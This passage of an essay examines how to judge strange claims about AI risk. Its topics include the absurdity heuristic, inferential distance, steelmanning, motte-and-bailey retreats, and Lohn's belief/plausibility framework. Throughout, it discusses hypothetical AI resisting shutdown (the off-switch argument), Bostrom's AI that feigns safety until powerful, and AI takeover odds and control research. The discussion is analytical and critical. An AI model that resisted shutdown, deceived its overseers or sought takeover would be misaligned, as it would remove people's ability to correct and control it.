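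The stare also became more useful once people explained it. By the early 1980s, philosophers had published arguments against modal realism, including that it would make morality pointless because any evil you refrain from doing happens in some other world anyway. This gave Lewis something to answer, and he replied that you should still avoid causing evil, whatever happens elsewhere. Similarly, someone who laughs at the idea of a robot guarding its off switch may be right, but nobody can check until they say which of the six steps they reject.

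### When common sense should give way

Rinard thinks that Moore, Lewis and Kelly give common sense too much protection. Nearly everyone agrees that science can overturn common sense. The usual reason for denying that philosophy can do the same is that science has observations to support it, whereas philosophy has only abstract premises. Rinard answers that science needs abstract premises too.

Rinard's main example is Einstein's special theory of relativity. We ordinarily believe that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not. According to relativity, the answer depends on how the observer is moving, and no observer's answer is uniquely correct. A rival theory preserves the common-sense belief by adding that one point of view is correct. It makes exactly the same predictions as relativity, so no experiment could decide between them. Most physicists prefer relativity because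 it is simpler, even though this means giving up a firm conviction about time. Rinard argues that if a preference for simplicity, which is a philosophical premise, can overturn a common-sense belief, other philosophical premises might too.

She also gives a counterexample to Kelly. Some gamblers believe that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. Such a gambler may have judged hundreds of runs this way before learning the principle that each toss is equally likely to come up heads or tails, whatever came before. This one principle conflicts with hundreds of judgements about cases, but the gambler should keep it, because the judgements all came from the same confusion and so their number adds little. Timothy Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues on other grounds that Kelly's case against scepticism fails.

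Some reactions to AI may resemble the gambler's. Someone who assumes that only creatures with feelings protect themselves will find every story about a machine resisting shutdown absurd for the same reason, so ten such reactions provide hardly more evidence than one.

However, Rinard shows only that an abstract argument can overturn common sense, not how often this happens. The preference for simplicity also has a long record of success in physics. Arguments about the goals of machines nobody has built yet have no such record, so a clash with common sense should count more heavily against them.

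### The absurdity heuristic

In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky (2007) makes the best-known case against trusting the feeling of absurdity when thinking about the future. The absurdity heuristic is a quick rule of thumb by which people judge an event less probable the less it resembles what they think of as typical. Yudkowsky accepts that this usually works, since most things don't fall upward, but he describes three situations in which it goes wrong.

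The feeling of absurdity is a bad guide when people know the underlying laws. Someone who can calculate how fast a helium balloon will rise should trust the calculation over the feeling that objects fall. The feeling is also a bad guide when it conflicts with good general evidence, such as statistics. Yudkowsky's example is studies finding that extra spending on medicine brings no net benefit, but this is a poor choice because researchers dispute the finding.

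The most important case for AI is forecasting many decades ahead, when the surface details of everyday life will have changed. In 1913, the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for telling investors that it would soon be possible to send the human voice across the Atlantic. Engineers did it in 1915. Yudkowsky writes that none of the twentieth century's surprises broke the conservation of energy, so he does not conclude that anything can happen. A reader objected that nuclear reactions do break the law as physicists understood it in the 1850s, before Einstein showed that mass is a form of energy. So even well-tested knowledge sometimes needs correcting, but it still rules out the inventor's engine.

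Yudkowsky goes further and claims that the absurdity heuristic did worse over the last few centuries than "maximum entropy", which means treating every outcome as equally likely, so people would have done better to say "I don't know".

Another reader doubted this, because the absurd-sounding things that came true are a highly selected sample. Yudkowsky would need to count all the absurd-sounding predictions, including those that failed. A third reader replied that calling a claim absurd means being very confident it is false, so dismissing a claim that way is a large error if it turns out to be true.

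Both readers are partly right. Suppose ten claims sound absurd and one of them turns out to be true. A forecaster's score is the product of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Someone who gave each claim a 10% chance scores 0.039. Someone who gave each claim 1% was overconfident and scores 0.009. Someone who said "I don't know" and gave each claim 50% scores 0.001, about nine times worse than the overconfident forecaster. The heuristic does badly only if people treat "absurd" as "practically impossible". A forecaster who gave each claim one chance in a million would score about a thousand times worse than the one who said 50%.

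Yudkowsky is right that strangeness alone cannot justify near-certainty about the distant future. But he has not shown that strangeness is no evidence at all, and he would need to show that for "I don't know" to be the better answer in general.

Nobody could do without the absurdity heuristic, since every argument eventually rests on a premise that people accept only because denying it seems absurd. In Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Scott Alexander defends having mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for an enormously long skyscraper. He could have calculated that it would cost ten times its budget, but that assumes the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could have checked their past projects, but that assumes they are not hiding some amazing construction technology.

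Alexander thinks it is fine to stop at the first such premise that everyone in the discussion accepts, but he objects to stopping at one in a live dispute. As a young man he read a book of pseudoscientific studies of extrasensory perception and looked for rebuttals, but found only people laughing at it. They were probably right to reject its conclusion, but they didn't help him see what was wrong with the studies.

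### The same reaction at two distances

The feeling that a claim is absurd is stronger evidence against it when true claims rarely cause that feeling. How often they do depends on inferential distance. True claims rarely sound absurd to you in a field you know well, but if you lack many of a field's concepts, many of its true claims will sound absurd, along with nearly all the false ones.

In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 claims are true, so you start with a 10% belief in each. In the familiar field, 2% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones sound absurd to you. In the distant field, 60% of the true claims and 95% of the false ones do.

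| | Familiar field | Distant field |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that sound absurd | 2 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| False claims that sound absurd | 720 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 to 40 | about 1 to 1.6 |
| Chance that an absurd-sounding claim is true | 0.3% | 6.6% |

The feeling of absurdity lowers a 10% belief to about 0.3% in the familiar field, which is usually low enough to stop thinking about the claim, but only to about 6.6% in the distant field. The feeling may be equally strong in both cases, so you cannot judge the evidence by how strong the feeling is.

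It would take about eight independent reactions in the distant field to provide as much evidence as one in the familiar field. If many people laugh at a claim for the same reason, their reactions are not independent.

Someone who has learned the concepts behind a claim and still finds it absurd has a better reason for doubt than someone who dismissed it because of a book's title. The sceptics who spent eight weeks on AI risk could explain the other side's arguments, so their disbelief deserves more weight than a newcomer's. But explanation cannot give anyone experience of a superintelligence, so the subject is unfamiliar even to experts.

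Inferential distance also varies from claim to claim. A programmer who has often seen software pursue a badly chosen objective will find the coffee robot example familiar, but may know no more than anyone else about how governments would respond to a dangerous AI.

### Is the gap in the argument or in the listener?

People who learn about inferential distance sometimes conclude that when an expert's argument seems ridiculous or full of gaps, the listener is much more likely to be missing some steps than the argument is to have a real flaw.

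This is good advice for a student reading a standard physics textbook, but terrible advice for an investor listening to someone who claims to have invented an engine that needs no fuel. The inventor may well know more about engines than the investor does, just as the textbook's author knows more about physics than the student. The advice fails the investor because arguments for fuelless engines are unsound, while most arguments in textbooks are sound.

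Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a listener sees an apparent gap in 80% of sound arguments, because they don't know some of the steps, and in 95% of unsound ones. If 90% of arguments of a given kind are sound, one with an apparent gap still has an 88% chance of being sound. If only 10% are sound, the chance is about 9%. With these numbers, the listener should attribute the gap to their own ignorance rather than a flaw in the argument only if more than about 54% of such arguments are sound.

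Nobody knows this percentage for strange arguments about the future of AI. The rule also fails when experts contradict each other. An outsider may see a gap in Russell's argument that machines will resist shutdown and another in LeCun's argument that engineers will prevent it. If the outsider attributes both gaps to inferential distance, they accept two incompatible conclusions.

It is more useful to point out the missing step and ask the speaker to supply it. A speaker with a sound argument usually can, although a persuasive speaker may also give a convincing answer for an unsound one.

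### A bold claim that came true and one that failed

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that solving it would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A prediction that AI would help prove it within the year would have sounded absurd to many people.

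On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check each step. Independent experts confirmed it the next day. Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

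Experts were surprised too. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime, and that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

In 2014, Nick Bostrom imagined a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the whole solar system into computing equipment. After Alpöge's announcement of the proof, Yudkowsky wrote that people had named this result in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The ability in Bostrom's story has arrived without the catastrophe. That does not refute Bostrom, who was describing what a machine with a badly chosen goal might do, but the proof does not show that the rest of the story is likely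 either. Understanding AI notes that the ability may not extend far beyond fields such as mathematics and coding.

Geoffrey Hinton's advice about radiologists turned out very differently. In 2016 he said to "stop training radiologists now" because computers would soon read medical images better than doctors. Ten years later radiologists are still in demand (Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*), and hospitals still train them. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) discusses how to do so now that AI can detect abnormalities, measure tumours and draft a first interpretation.

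Hinton explained his mistake in a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). He had not foreseen that faster and cheaper readings would lead hospitals to do more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who read scans all day and never talked to people. Hinton was largely right that AI would learn to read scans, but he wrongly assumed, without saying so, that hospitals would then no longer need radiologists.

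The Riemann proof shows what an AI can do, whereas Hinton's forecast also depended on how hospitals would respond. A forecast of human extinction needs premises about both AI's abilities and people's responses. Dismissing it because no AI could ever be clever enough is therefore harder to justify than doubting a step about how people and institutions would react.

### Why remembered successes mislead

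Cases like de Forest's or the Riemann proof, in which people laughed at a claim, are weak evidence that their laughter at AI risk means little. One reader of *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* answered that argument with the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown.

People retell the stories of ridiculed inventors who turned out to be right, because they are good stories, and soon forget most of the inventors who turned out to be wrong. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 absurd-sounding claims come true. If people remember half of the successes but only 1% of the failures, they will remember ten successes and about ten failures. Absurd-sounding claims will then seem to come true half the time, rather than 2% of the time.

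Failed forecasts can be memorable too, especially when someone famous made them. People who want to dismiss warnings about AI have good reason to keep retelling the story about radiologists, so sceptics' favourite examples are no more representative than enthusiasts'.

A fair estimate requires a list of claims written down before anyone knew the outcomes. The reader who objected to Yudkowsky's selected sample remembered such a list from 1900, on which perhaps half of the predictions were right or close. But that is one person's recollection, and the predictions may not have sounded absurd in 1900.

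Alexander recommends making predictions to find out how often your sense of absurdity is right. If a third of the things you give a 1% chance happen, you are dismissing claims too quickly. This works well for claims that can be checked within a few years, but nobody can build up a track record of predictions about human extinction.

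## Establishing what is being claimed

People can't judge a claim about AI until they have worked out what it means. Speakers leave out steps, journalists shorten their statements, and an hour of explanation may turn "everyone will die" into "nobody can rule it out". A listener can easily attack something the speaker never meant, and can also agree to a mild claim but think they have accepted a startling one.

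### The principle of charity

The usual protection against attacking the wrong claim is the *principle of charity*, which began as advice for translators. The philosopher W. V. Quine warned that when a translation makes someone say something startlingly false, a hidden difference in language is probably the cause, as Ludwig explains in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*.

Donald Davidson made the principle much stronger by arguing that to interpret someone's speech at all, we must assume that they are largely rational and that most of their beliefs are true. Ludwig's example is the belief that there is a gun in a desk drawer. We would not credit someone with that belief unless they also believed that guns fire bullets, that drawers open, that a desk is larger than its drawer, and so on. If they got all of that wrong, we would have no idea what they were thinking about.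 Davidson later said that "charity" was a misnomer, because the principle is a condition of understanding people and has nothing to do with kindness.

A well-known psychology experiment shows how charity works. People see four cards marked E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The right answer is E and 4, because only a vowel with an even number would break the rule, but many people turn over E and 5.

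Some psychologists concluded from such results that people are irrational. Ludwig points out that in ordinary speech "if" often works in both directions. A card cheat who says "If it has this mark on the back, it's an ace" implies that all the aces have the mark. Someone who understands the rule about vowels this way has a good reason to turn over the 5. This charitable reading doesn't explain why they failed to turn over the 4, which is still a mistake and may be plain inattention.

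Davidson's principle is about a person's beliefs as a whole, most of which concern ordinary things such as desks and drawers. It gives no reason to think that a particular surprising belief about superintelligence is true, or even sensible.

Charity in argument is a rule of conduct that people can follow or ignore. In a draft of *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, Stevens defines it as interpreting an argument as giving stronger rather than weaker reasons when the wording and background make that reading plausible, even if it goes against one's first impression. In an earlier paper, *Charity for moral reasons?* (2021), Stevens argues that we have a moral duty to do this, but that other duties can outweigh it and the effort it requires depends on the kind of conversation.

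People disagree about how charitably to interpret an argument. In *A New Approach to Charity*, Govier favours a moderate principle of charity but finds that textbooks usually recommend a strong one, under which readers should make the argument as rational as possible. The strong version can easily produce an argument the speaker never had in mind.

### Steelmen, Rapoport's rules and the ideological Turing test

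"Charity" can refer to several activities. One is *charitable reading*, which means taking a claim to be the most reasonable thing the speaker could plausibly mean. If a speaker says that an advanced AI won't let anyone switch it off, a charitable listener would take the claim to be about machines that plan toward goals, and would not object that household appliances have never resisted being switched off.

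A *steelman* is the strongest version of a position a critic can build, whether or not anyone holds it. The name plays on "straw man", a version that is easy to refute. If the speaker has forgotten that engineers could penalise a machine for touching its switch, a critic might repair the argument by adding that engineers cannot foresee every way the machine could stay on. The repaired argument is better, but the speaker may never have thought of it and may not agree with it.

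The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends a procedure that he credits to the social psychologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport. As Dennett describes it in *Seven Tools for Thinking*, a critic should:

1. restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that they wish they had put it that way;
2. list any points of agreement, especially unusual ones;
3. mention anything they have learned from the other person;
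4. only then begin to criticise.

Dennett admits that he always finds this something of a struggle. He does not think it requires critics to be gentle, and says they should point out obvious contradictions forcefully.

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter standard in a post for Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman, another economist, had said that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives cannot explain liberal ones. Caplan suggested checking this with an *ideological Turing test*, in which a person tries to pass for someone with opposing views, much as a computer tries to pass for a human in a Turing test. Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room and answer questions from liberal readers for an hour. Afterward, the readers would vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would then try the same among libertarians.

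| Practice | What the critic produces | How to tell whether it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable reading | The most reasonable thing the speaker could plausibly mean | It fits the speaker's words and other statements |
| Steelman | The strongest version the critic can build | The argument is stronger than the original |
| Rapoport's first rule | A restatement of the speaker's position | The speaker is pleased with it |
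| Ideological Turing test | A statement of the view that could pass for a believer's | People who hold the view accept it as theirs |

The choice of judges matters in Caplan's test. A reader of his post suspected that a liberal pretending to be a conservative would find it much easier to fool other liberals than to fool conservatives. Likewise, a sceptic who wants to know whether they have understood the case for worrying about AI should ask people who are worried, because other sceptics may share the same misunderstanding.

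Another reader, the economist David Friedman, remembered wearing a badge for the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater as a Harvard student in 1964. A friendly stranger asked how he could support such a man. On one issue after another, Friedman gave an argument the stranger had clearly never heard and could not immediately answer. The stranger finally asked, tentatively, whether he was defending these positions as a joke, evidently never having considered that an intelligent person might hold them.

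Caplan also suggests in his Econlib post that a position is less likely to be right if someone can explain it correctly and still disagrees with it. This is weak evidence at best. Most of the sceptical and concerned participants in the eight-week project could summarise each other's arguments, so by this reasoning both sides would be less likely to be right.

### Can charity hide the real claim?

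In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues that people should mostly give up charitable interpretation and keep steelmanning for special occasions. ("ITT" stands for ideological Turing test.) He argues that what a person believes is a question of fact. Someone who substitutes a better belief for the person's mistaken one hasn't answered that question, and will find it harder to notice the mistake or to understand why the person acts as they do.

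Bensinger also complains that "charity" mixes up being friendly with being accurate. He recommends being civil and guarding against the tendency to think too badly of opponents, but he wants people to keep both separate from finding out what someone thinks. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, whose essays the sceptics read in the eight-week project, as saying that steelmen of his arguments rarely resemble his views. Yudkowsky has made the same complaint, and thinks steelmen are usually weaker than the original.

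A listener who looks for the most reasonable version of a strange claim will tend to choose the one closest to what they already believe. This is most likely to mislead them when the inferential distance is long. For example, a charitable reader might take the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a figure of speech for "AI could do a lot of harm". Yudkowsky and Soares rule out that reading, so a hostile reader who takes the title literally has understood them better.

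Philosophers have noticed the problem too. *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (Aikin and Casey, 2016) describes an "iron man" fallacy, in which someone inappropriately makes an opponent's argument stronger than it was. Stevens (2025) calls charity "toxic" when it distorts what a person said instead of preventing distortion. A participant in the discussion of *ITT-passing and civility are good* recalled hearing of a debating website whose moderators took charity to mean that people are basically good and so barred cynical arguments, which made it impossible to debate corruption properly. A similar rule would prevent anyone from arguing that an AI company will cut corners on safety.

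The programmer and writer Zack M. Davis thinks Bensinger has it backwards. In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024), he argues that people usually want to know about the world rather than about each other's beliefs. Davis could not pass as a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception, and accepts this because learning to do so would take too long. He also wants critics to tell him about his mistakes without first learning to imitate him. When a colleague suggests a flawed improvement to a program, a programmer fixes the suggestion and uses it, and Davis thinks people should treat arguments the same way.

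Some of Bensinger's readers also defended steelmanning. One described arguing about free will with a religious person for over an hour. At the end, the religious person revealed that they already accepted the main point in their own terms, since they believed that humans are free even though God knows the future. They had objected only to misleading wording. If they had offered their own best version of the argument earlier, the two could have spent the hour on a real disagreement.

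Bensinger replied that any good discussion should consider the strong arguments on both sides, whoever thought of them. He worries that treating steelmanning as a basic courtesy can make it harder to understand views that rest on an unfamiliar background. Davis concedes that people sometimes make an argument worse while thinking they are improving it, and that the ideological Turing test is then the right remedy.

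The two therefore disagree mostly about how often each practice is useful. One of Davis's readers suggested that steelmanning is best for positions rather than for people, which seems right. Someone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous should look for the best arguments from any source, but an account of what Yudkowsky thinks about it should report his own arguments, including the bad ones. The safest approach is to report his arguments first and to label any improvement as one's own.

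None of this requires agreement. A listener who can restate all six steps of the off-switch argument has understood it and is in a good position to reject the third. A lawyer can summarise the other side's case without giving up their own, but speakers sometimes treat a fair summary as a concession, and listeners sometimes refuse to give one for fear of conceding.

### Claims that change while someone explains them

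An explanation often ends with a milder claim than it began with. There are innocent and less innocent reasons for this.

Other people may have dropped a caveat that the speaker included from the start. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* (2025), a LessWrong post, quotes an earlier essay that calls this "hedge drift". For example, a scientist says a result holds under certain conditions, a journalist leaves out the conditions, and readers remember the bold version. The earlier essay adds that some speakers may want this, since they get the publicity of a bold claim but have to defend only a careful one. A reader can check the original text for an honest caveat.

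The speaker may also have exaggerated. Suppose someone says that AI will replace every programmer by next summer but, when asked, immediately admits they meant a lot of programmers over several years. They were speaking loosely, which is a minor fault if they then stop making the original claim.

Some claims are ambiguous. Dennett uses the word *deepity* for a sentence with two readings, one that is true but trivial and another that is false but would be earth-shaking if true. His example is "Love is just a word," which is true of the word "love" but false of love itself. The sentence feels both true and profound when a reader doesn't separate the two readings.

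Both sides of the AI debate use sentences that are true in one sense but misleading in another. "AI is just mathematics" is true in the sense that a computer running an AI does arithmetic. It sounds reassuring, but a guided missile's computer also does arithmetic. "Nobody understands how AI works" is true in the sense that nobody can explain what each of a large model's billions of numbers contributes. It is false if it means that researchers know nothing about why models behave as they do. In an abstract reprinted by Language Log (2026), Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni argue that single terms such as "hallucination", "alignment" and "agent" cause a similar problem, because they have both a narrow technical meaning and a broader everyday one.

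The most troublesome pattern is the *retreat to a weaker claim*, in which someone defends a modest claim when challenged and asserts a bold one the rest of the time. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel described it in a 2005 paper on postmodernism and named it after the medieval motte-and-bailey castle. The *bailey*, which represents the bold claim, is pleasant land behind a ditch, where people want to live but which they cannot hold against a serious attack. The *motte*, which represents the modest claim, is a dark, damp stone tower on a mound. People retreat to the motte when attackers come and return to the bailey once the attackers leave.

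The Slate Star Codex post *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* helped popularize the idea. It gives the example of "reality is socially constructed", whose modest meaning is that people see the world through their culture's categories. One culture might call a bluish-green shade blue, while another calls it green.

In a later post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Shackel explains that he was describing a doctrine, not a fallacy. A fallacy is a bad argument, and two people who say different things have not jointly made one. But when people support the same doctrine, the careful ones can defend the modest claim while the enthusiastic ones spread the bold one. Shackel thinks critics may fairly point this out.

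It is a fair criticism of a movement, but it does not show that any particular member is dishonest. A researcher who says that AI carries a serious risk is not responsible for a stranger's online claim that everyone will be dead by 2030. She becomes partly responsible if she encourages the stranger or uses the alarm he causes to support her own proposals.

People can also use agreement on a modest statement as a first step towards something bigger. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball objected that this was a prelude to giving global institutions a monopoly over the technology, which many signatories might not want. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* supports simple statements like this but calls the concern reasonable,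 and recommends that people with a larger aim say so openly.

### Writing the claim down

A listener can detect most of these changes by writing down the claim as the speaker first made it, including any conditions, and then writing the new version beside it after the explanation. The listener can then compare what each version predicts, with roughly what probability and by when, and what people should do if it is true. If these match, the explanation has made the claim clearer, but if they differ, the speaker has explained a different claim.

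Suppose someone says that AI will take most office jobs within five years and, when questioned, explains that AI will change how most office workers do their jobs. The explanation could be true without anyone losing a job, so a listener who finds it convincing has no reason yet to expect mass unemployment. It might justify some training courses, whereas mass unemployment might justify a new system of welfare payments.

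Writing the claim down helps because people's memory of the original wording changes along with the conversation. A reader of *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* suggested that people would find it harder to retreat to a weaker claim if they had to set out their arguments visually, since the arguments would then stay fixed.

If the versions differ, the listener should ask the speaker which one they believe. A speaker who gives up the bold version has corrected a mistake and deserves some credit. Giving it up counts as a retreat only if the speaker returns to it later, in front of a less critical audience. The listener cannot determine the speaker's motives from this test, and a confused speaker may switch versions without noticing.

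Accusations of being uncharitable can interfere with establishing what is being claimed. Bensinger points out that if an argument makes someone's conclusion sound absurd, they can dismiss it by saying the critic must have misread them, without ever giving the correct reading. The best reply is to ask them for the correct reading in writing.

### "Could happen" and "will probably happen"

Many claims about AI begin as forecasts but, when challenged, become claims that the opposite has not been proved. Someone who says that AI will kill everyone may answer an objection by saying that nobody can prove it won't. A sceptic may similarly move from "AI will not cause a catastrophe" to "nobody has shown that it will".

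Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, offers a way to keep these apart. Andrew Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are unknown. Three questions about the next roll then have different answers:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
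|---|---|---|
| How much of the evidence supports a star? | 1/6 | One side certainly has a star |
| How likely is a star? | 1/3 | One of the three sides you have seen has a star |
| How plausible is a star? | 4/6 | Only two sides certainly have no star |

Lohn calls the first number *Belief* and the last *Plausibility*. (His "Belief" is narrower than an ordinary degree of belief.) The gap between the two numbers, 3/6, represents ignorance. If you had seen all six sides, the three answers would be the same.

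He then describes an expert's view of AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: the weight of evidence for a catastrophe, the weight of evidence against it, and ignorance. The probability is the evidence for divided by all the evidence:

probability = evidence for ÷ (evidence for + evidence against)

An expert who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 25% might assign 0.25 to evidence for it, 0.75 to evidence against it and nothing to ignorance. Another might assign 0.001 to evidence for, 0.003 to evidence against and 0.996 to ignorance, which also gives 25%. The second expert is saying that hardly anyone knows anything about the question. If their evidence for a catastrophe rose from 0.001 to 0.003, their probability would jump to 50%, so a policymaker should expect their figure to be much less stable than the first expert's.

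Lohn applies this to the two groups in the eight-week project, whose starting probabilities of 0.1% and 25% differed by a factor of 250. It is mathematically possible that both groups had exactly the same evidence for a catastrophe, 0.0005, while the sceptics had 0.4995 against it and the concerned group had only 0.0015, with ignorance making up the rest. The groups would then disagree only about the reasons for feeling safe. Lohn does not think this is what happened, because the concerned group also gave positive reasons for expecting a catastrophe, but nobody asked the participants the questions that would settle it.

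He therefore recommends asking experts how likely this is, how strong the evidence is that it will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The last two are good questions for an outsider too, since someone who has weakened a claim from "will" to "could" usually struggles to answer the first of them.

The questions are more useful than the numbers. Lohn acknowledges that different rules for combining experts' answers can give very different results. In his example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, but 3% or 4%, depending on the rule, if the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe.

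High plausibility is also easy to reach. Someone who knows nothing about a subject must give every outcome a plausibility of 100%, so they would find it fully plausible both that AI will kill everyone and that AI will save everyone from some other disaster. Anyone who has to act on incomplete evidence still needs something like a probability, just as a gambler offered a bet on the die has to decide what price to pay.

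### The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book

In 2025, even people worried about AI argued over whether the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was reasonable. The title omits the book's condition that the superintelligence is built with techniques and understanding like today's. That condition was always part of the claim, since it appears in the sentence that states the thesis. Omitting it doesn't change the practical advice. Nobody has better techniques yet, so both versions imply that nobody should build a superintelligence now.

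The words "everyone dies" are more of a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares mean that extinction would follow, not that it might. A defender who explains the title as "superintelligence would be very dangerous" is making a weaker claim, which many critics of the book accept.

One such critic is a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. He gave AI a 35% chance of taking over. He objected to an online essay in which MIRI made a similar case, because he thought it assumed that AI would pass quickly from well below human ability to far above it. If roughly human-level AI existed for a few years first, people could study how AIs become misaligned, test remedies and use these AIs to help with the research. By one estimate in the discussion, three years of this would make a takeover about a third as likely.

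Someone on the MIRI side replied that a short introduction for newcomers can't cover every variation, and that this one wouldn't change the advice. The researcher answered that many thoughtful readers disagree with MIRI because of those years, so leaving them out misrepresents the argument.

Another defender compared the problem to raising dragons in a city. You can practise on baby dragons, but one day they will be strong enough to burn the city down, and what you have learned must work the first time. This is true whether they take a day or a decade to grow. The researcher agreed that no plan can remove all of this risk, but denied that the plan would therefore probably fail, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. The dragon analogy is a good argument that disaster could happen, but it does not show that disaster will happen, which is what the title claims.

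A 35% chance of takeover and near-certain extinction are very different forecasts, but they can lead to the same policy, because many people would stop building something with a 35% chance of taking over the world. So agreeing with the book's advice is poor evidence that someone agrees with its title, as Jack Shanahan's sceptical endorsement shows.

Some readers feared that the title would commit them to more than it states. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* lists two such worries: that accepting the thesis means accepting Yudkowsky's whole way of thinking about AI, and that it means accepting a huge regulatory system too bureaucratic to solve the problem. Neither follows from the thesis, so a reader can accept it and still argue about both.

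### Airstrikes on data centres

In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should shut down the large computer clusters used to train AI, limit how much computing power anyone may use for training, and make international agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere. If a country outside the agreement was building such a cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear powers in the alliance should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs.

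Headlines and social media posts soon shortened this to a call for bombing data centres, and some people thought Yudkowsky was proposing nuclear strikes. He objected that he was describing how states would enforce an agreement, not encouraging individuals to commit violence.

The shortened version fails the test because a person who believed it might support bombing a data centre in Virginia tomorrow, whereas the original supports no airstrikes if every country complies. The original also says governments should be ready to risk nuclear war, but it does not suggest using nuclear weapons against computers.

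Some defences of the passage also fail. Yudkowsky's proposal went beyond ordinary treaty enforcement, though supporters sometimes say that was all he wanted. Most treaties bind only the countries that join them, and the usual penalties for breaking one are things like sanctions. Yudkowsky was prepared to attack a country that had never signed, at some risk of nuclear war, so people can find the passage alarming without having misread it.

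A critic might reasonably argue that threatening a nuclear power over a computer cluster could cause the kind of disaster the ban is meant to prevent. A supporter can answer that every law ultimately depends on force, and that it is more honest to say so. MIRI does not seem to have retreated to a weaker claim on this subject. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* credits it with consistently acknowledging that "you should be willing to go to war over illegal datacenters".

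### Understanding human values and caring about them

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, has accused people worried about AI risk of reinterpreting a failed prediction. He says that around 2015 many of them expected that building a general AI that follows human values would be hard. Language models such as GPT-4 turned out to be fairly general, and they mostly did what people asked. Barnett thought this should make everyone more optimistic, though he did not claim the problem was solved.

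People kept replying to him that nobody had ever said an AI would fail to *understand* human values, because the hard part was always getting it to *care* about them.

The distinction between understanding what someone meant and having the goal of doing it is real, and it was written down before language models succeeded. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom discussed a machine whose goal is to make people happy and which puts electrodes in their brains. He wrote that the machine might fully understand that its makers had meant something else, but its goal would be to make people happy, not to do what its makers meant.

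However, this answer misunderstands Barnett, even though it comes from people who often tell critics that they have misunderstood the argument. He claimed that the models actually carry out people's intentions, not that they understand them. He complained that the conversation would keep repeating itself because the other person replied each time to a claim about understanding.

One concerned participant then gave a better answer, saying they had expected this behaviour too. *Superintelligence* describes AI systems that become safer and more reliable as they improve, until they are powerful enough to turn against people. Barnett replied that in Bostrom's main example the AI is only pretending, and that GPT-4 did not seem to be pretending. The participant pointed out that Bostrom had also described an AI that sincerely tries to please its makers until it becomes clever enough to think of the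 electrodes. They added that GPT-4 was barely an agent and so was not the kind of system anyone had warned about.

Barnett warned that this last reply could let people dismiss any evidence against the worry by saying that every AI that turns out to be safe and useful is "not the kind we were worried about". And if safe AIs can do the same work as dangerous ones, people can build the safe ones instead.

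How much GPT-4's good behaviour should change anyone's mind depends on how strongly each side expected early general AIs to be obedient. If the worried side thought obedience as likely as the optimists did, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the good behaviour favours neither side. If the worried side gave it a 70% chance and the optimists 95%, the ratio is about 1.4 in the optimists' favour, which is a reason to worry slightly less. Without such numbers from 2015, both sides can remember their expectations in whatever way suits them.

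The two turned out to disagree less than the first answer suggested. The concerned participant said that language models had made them somewhat more hopeful about the technical problem, but that other developments had made them more worried. They still put the probability of catastrophe above 50%. Barnett agreed that alignment might become very difficult above some level of intelligence.

He also made a checkable prediction that over the next few years AI systems would become much better at acting on their own while remaining about as easy to correct. The first half has come true. People still disagree about the second, as their reactions to the OpenAI incident in July 2026 showed.

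## How to weigh an argument with many steps

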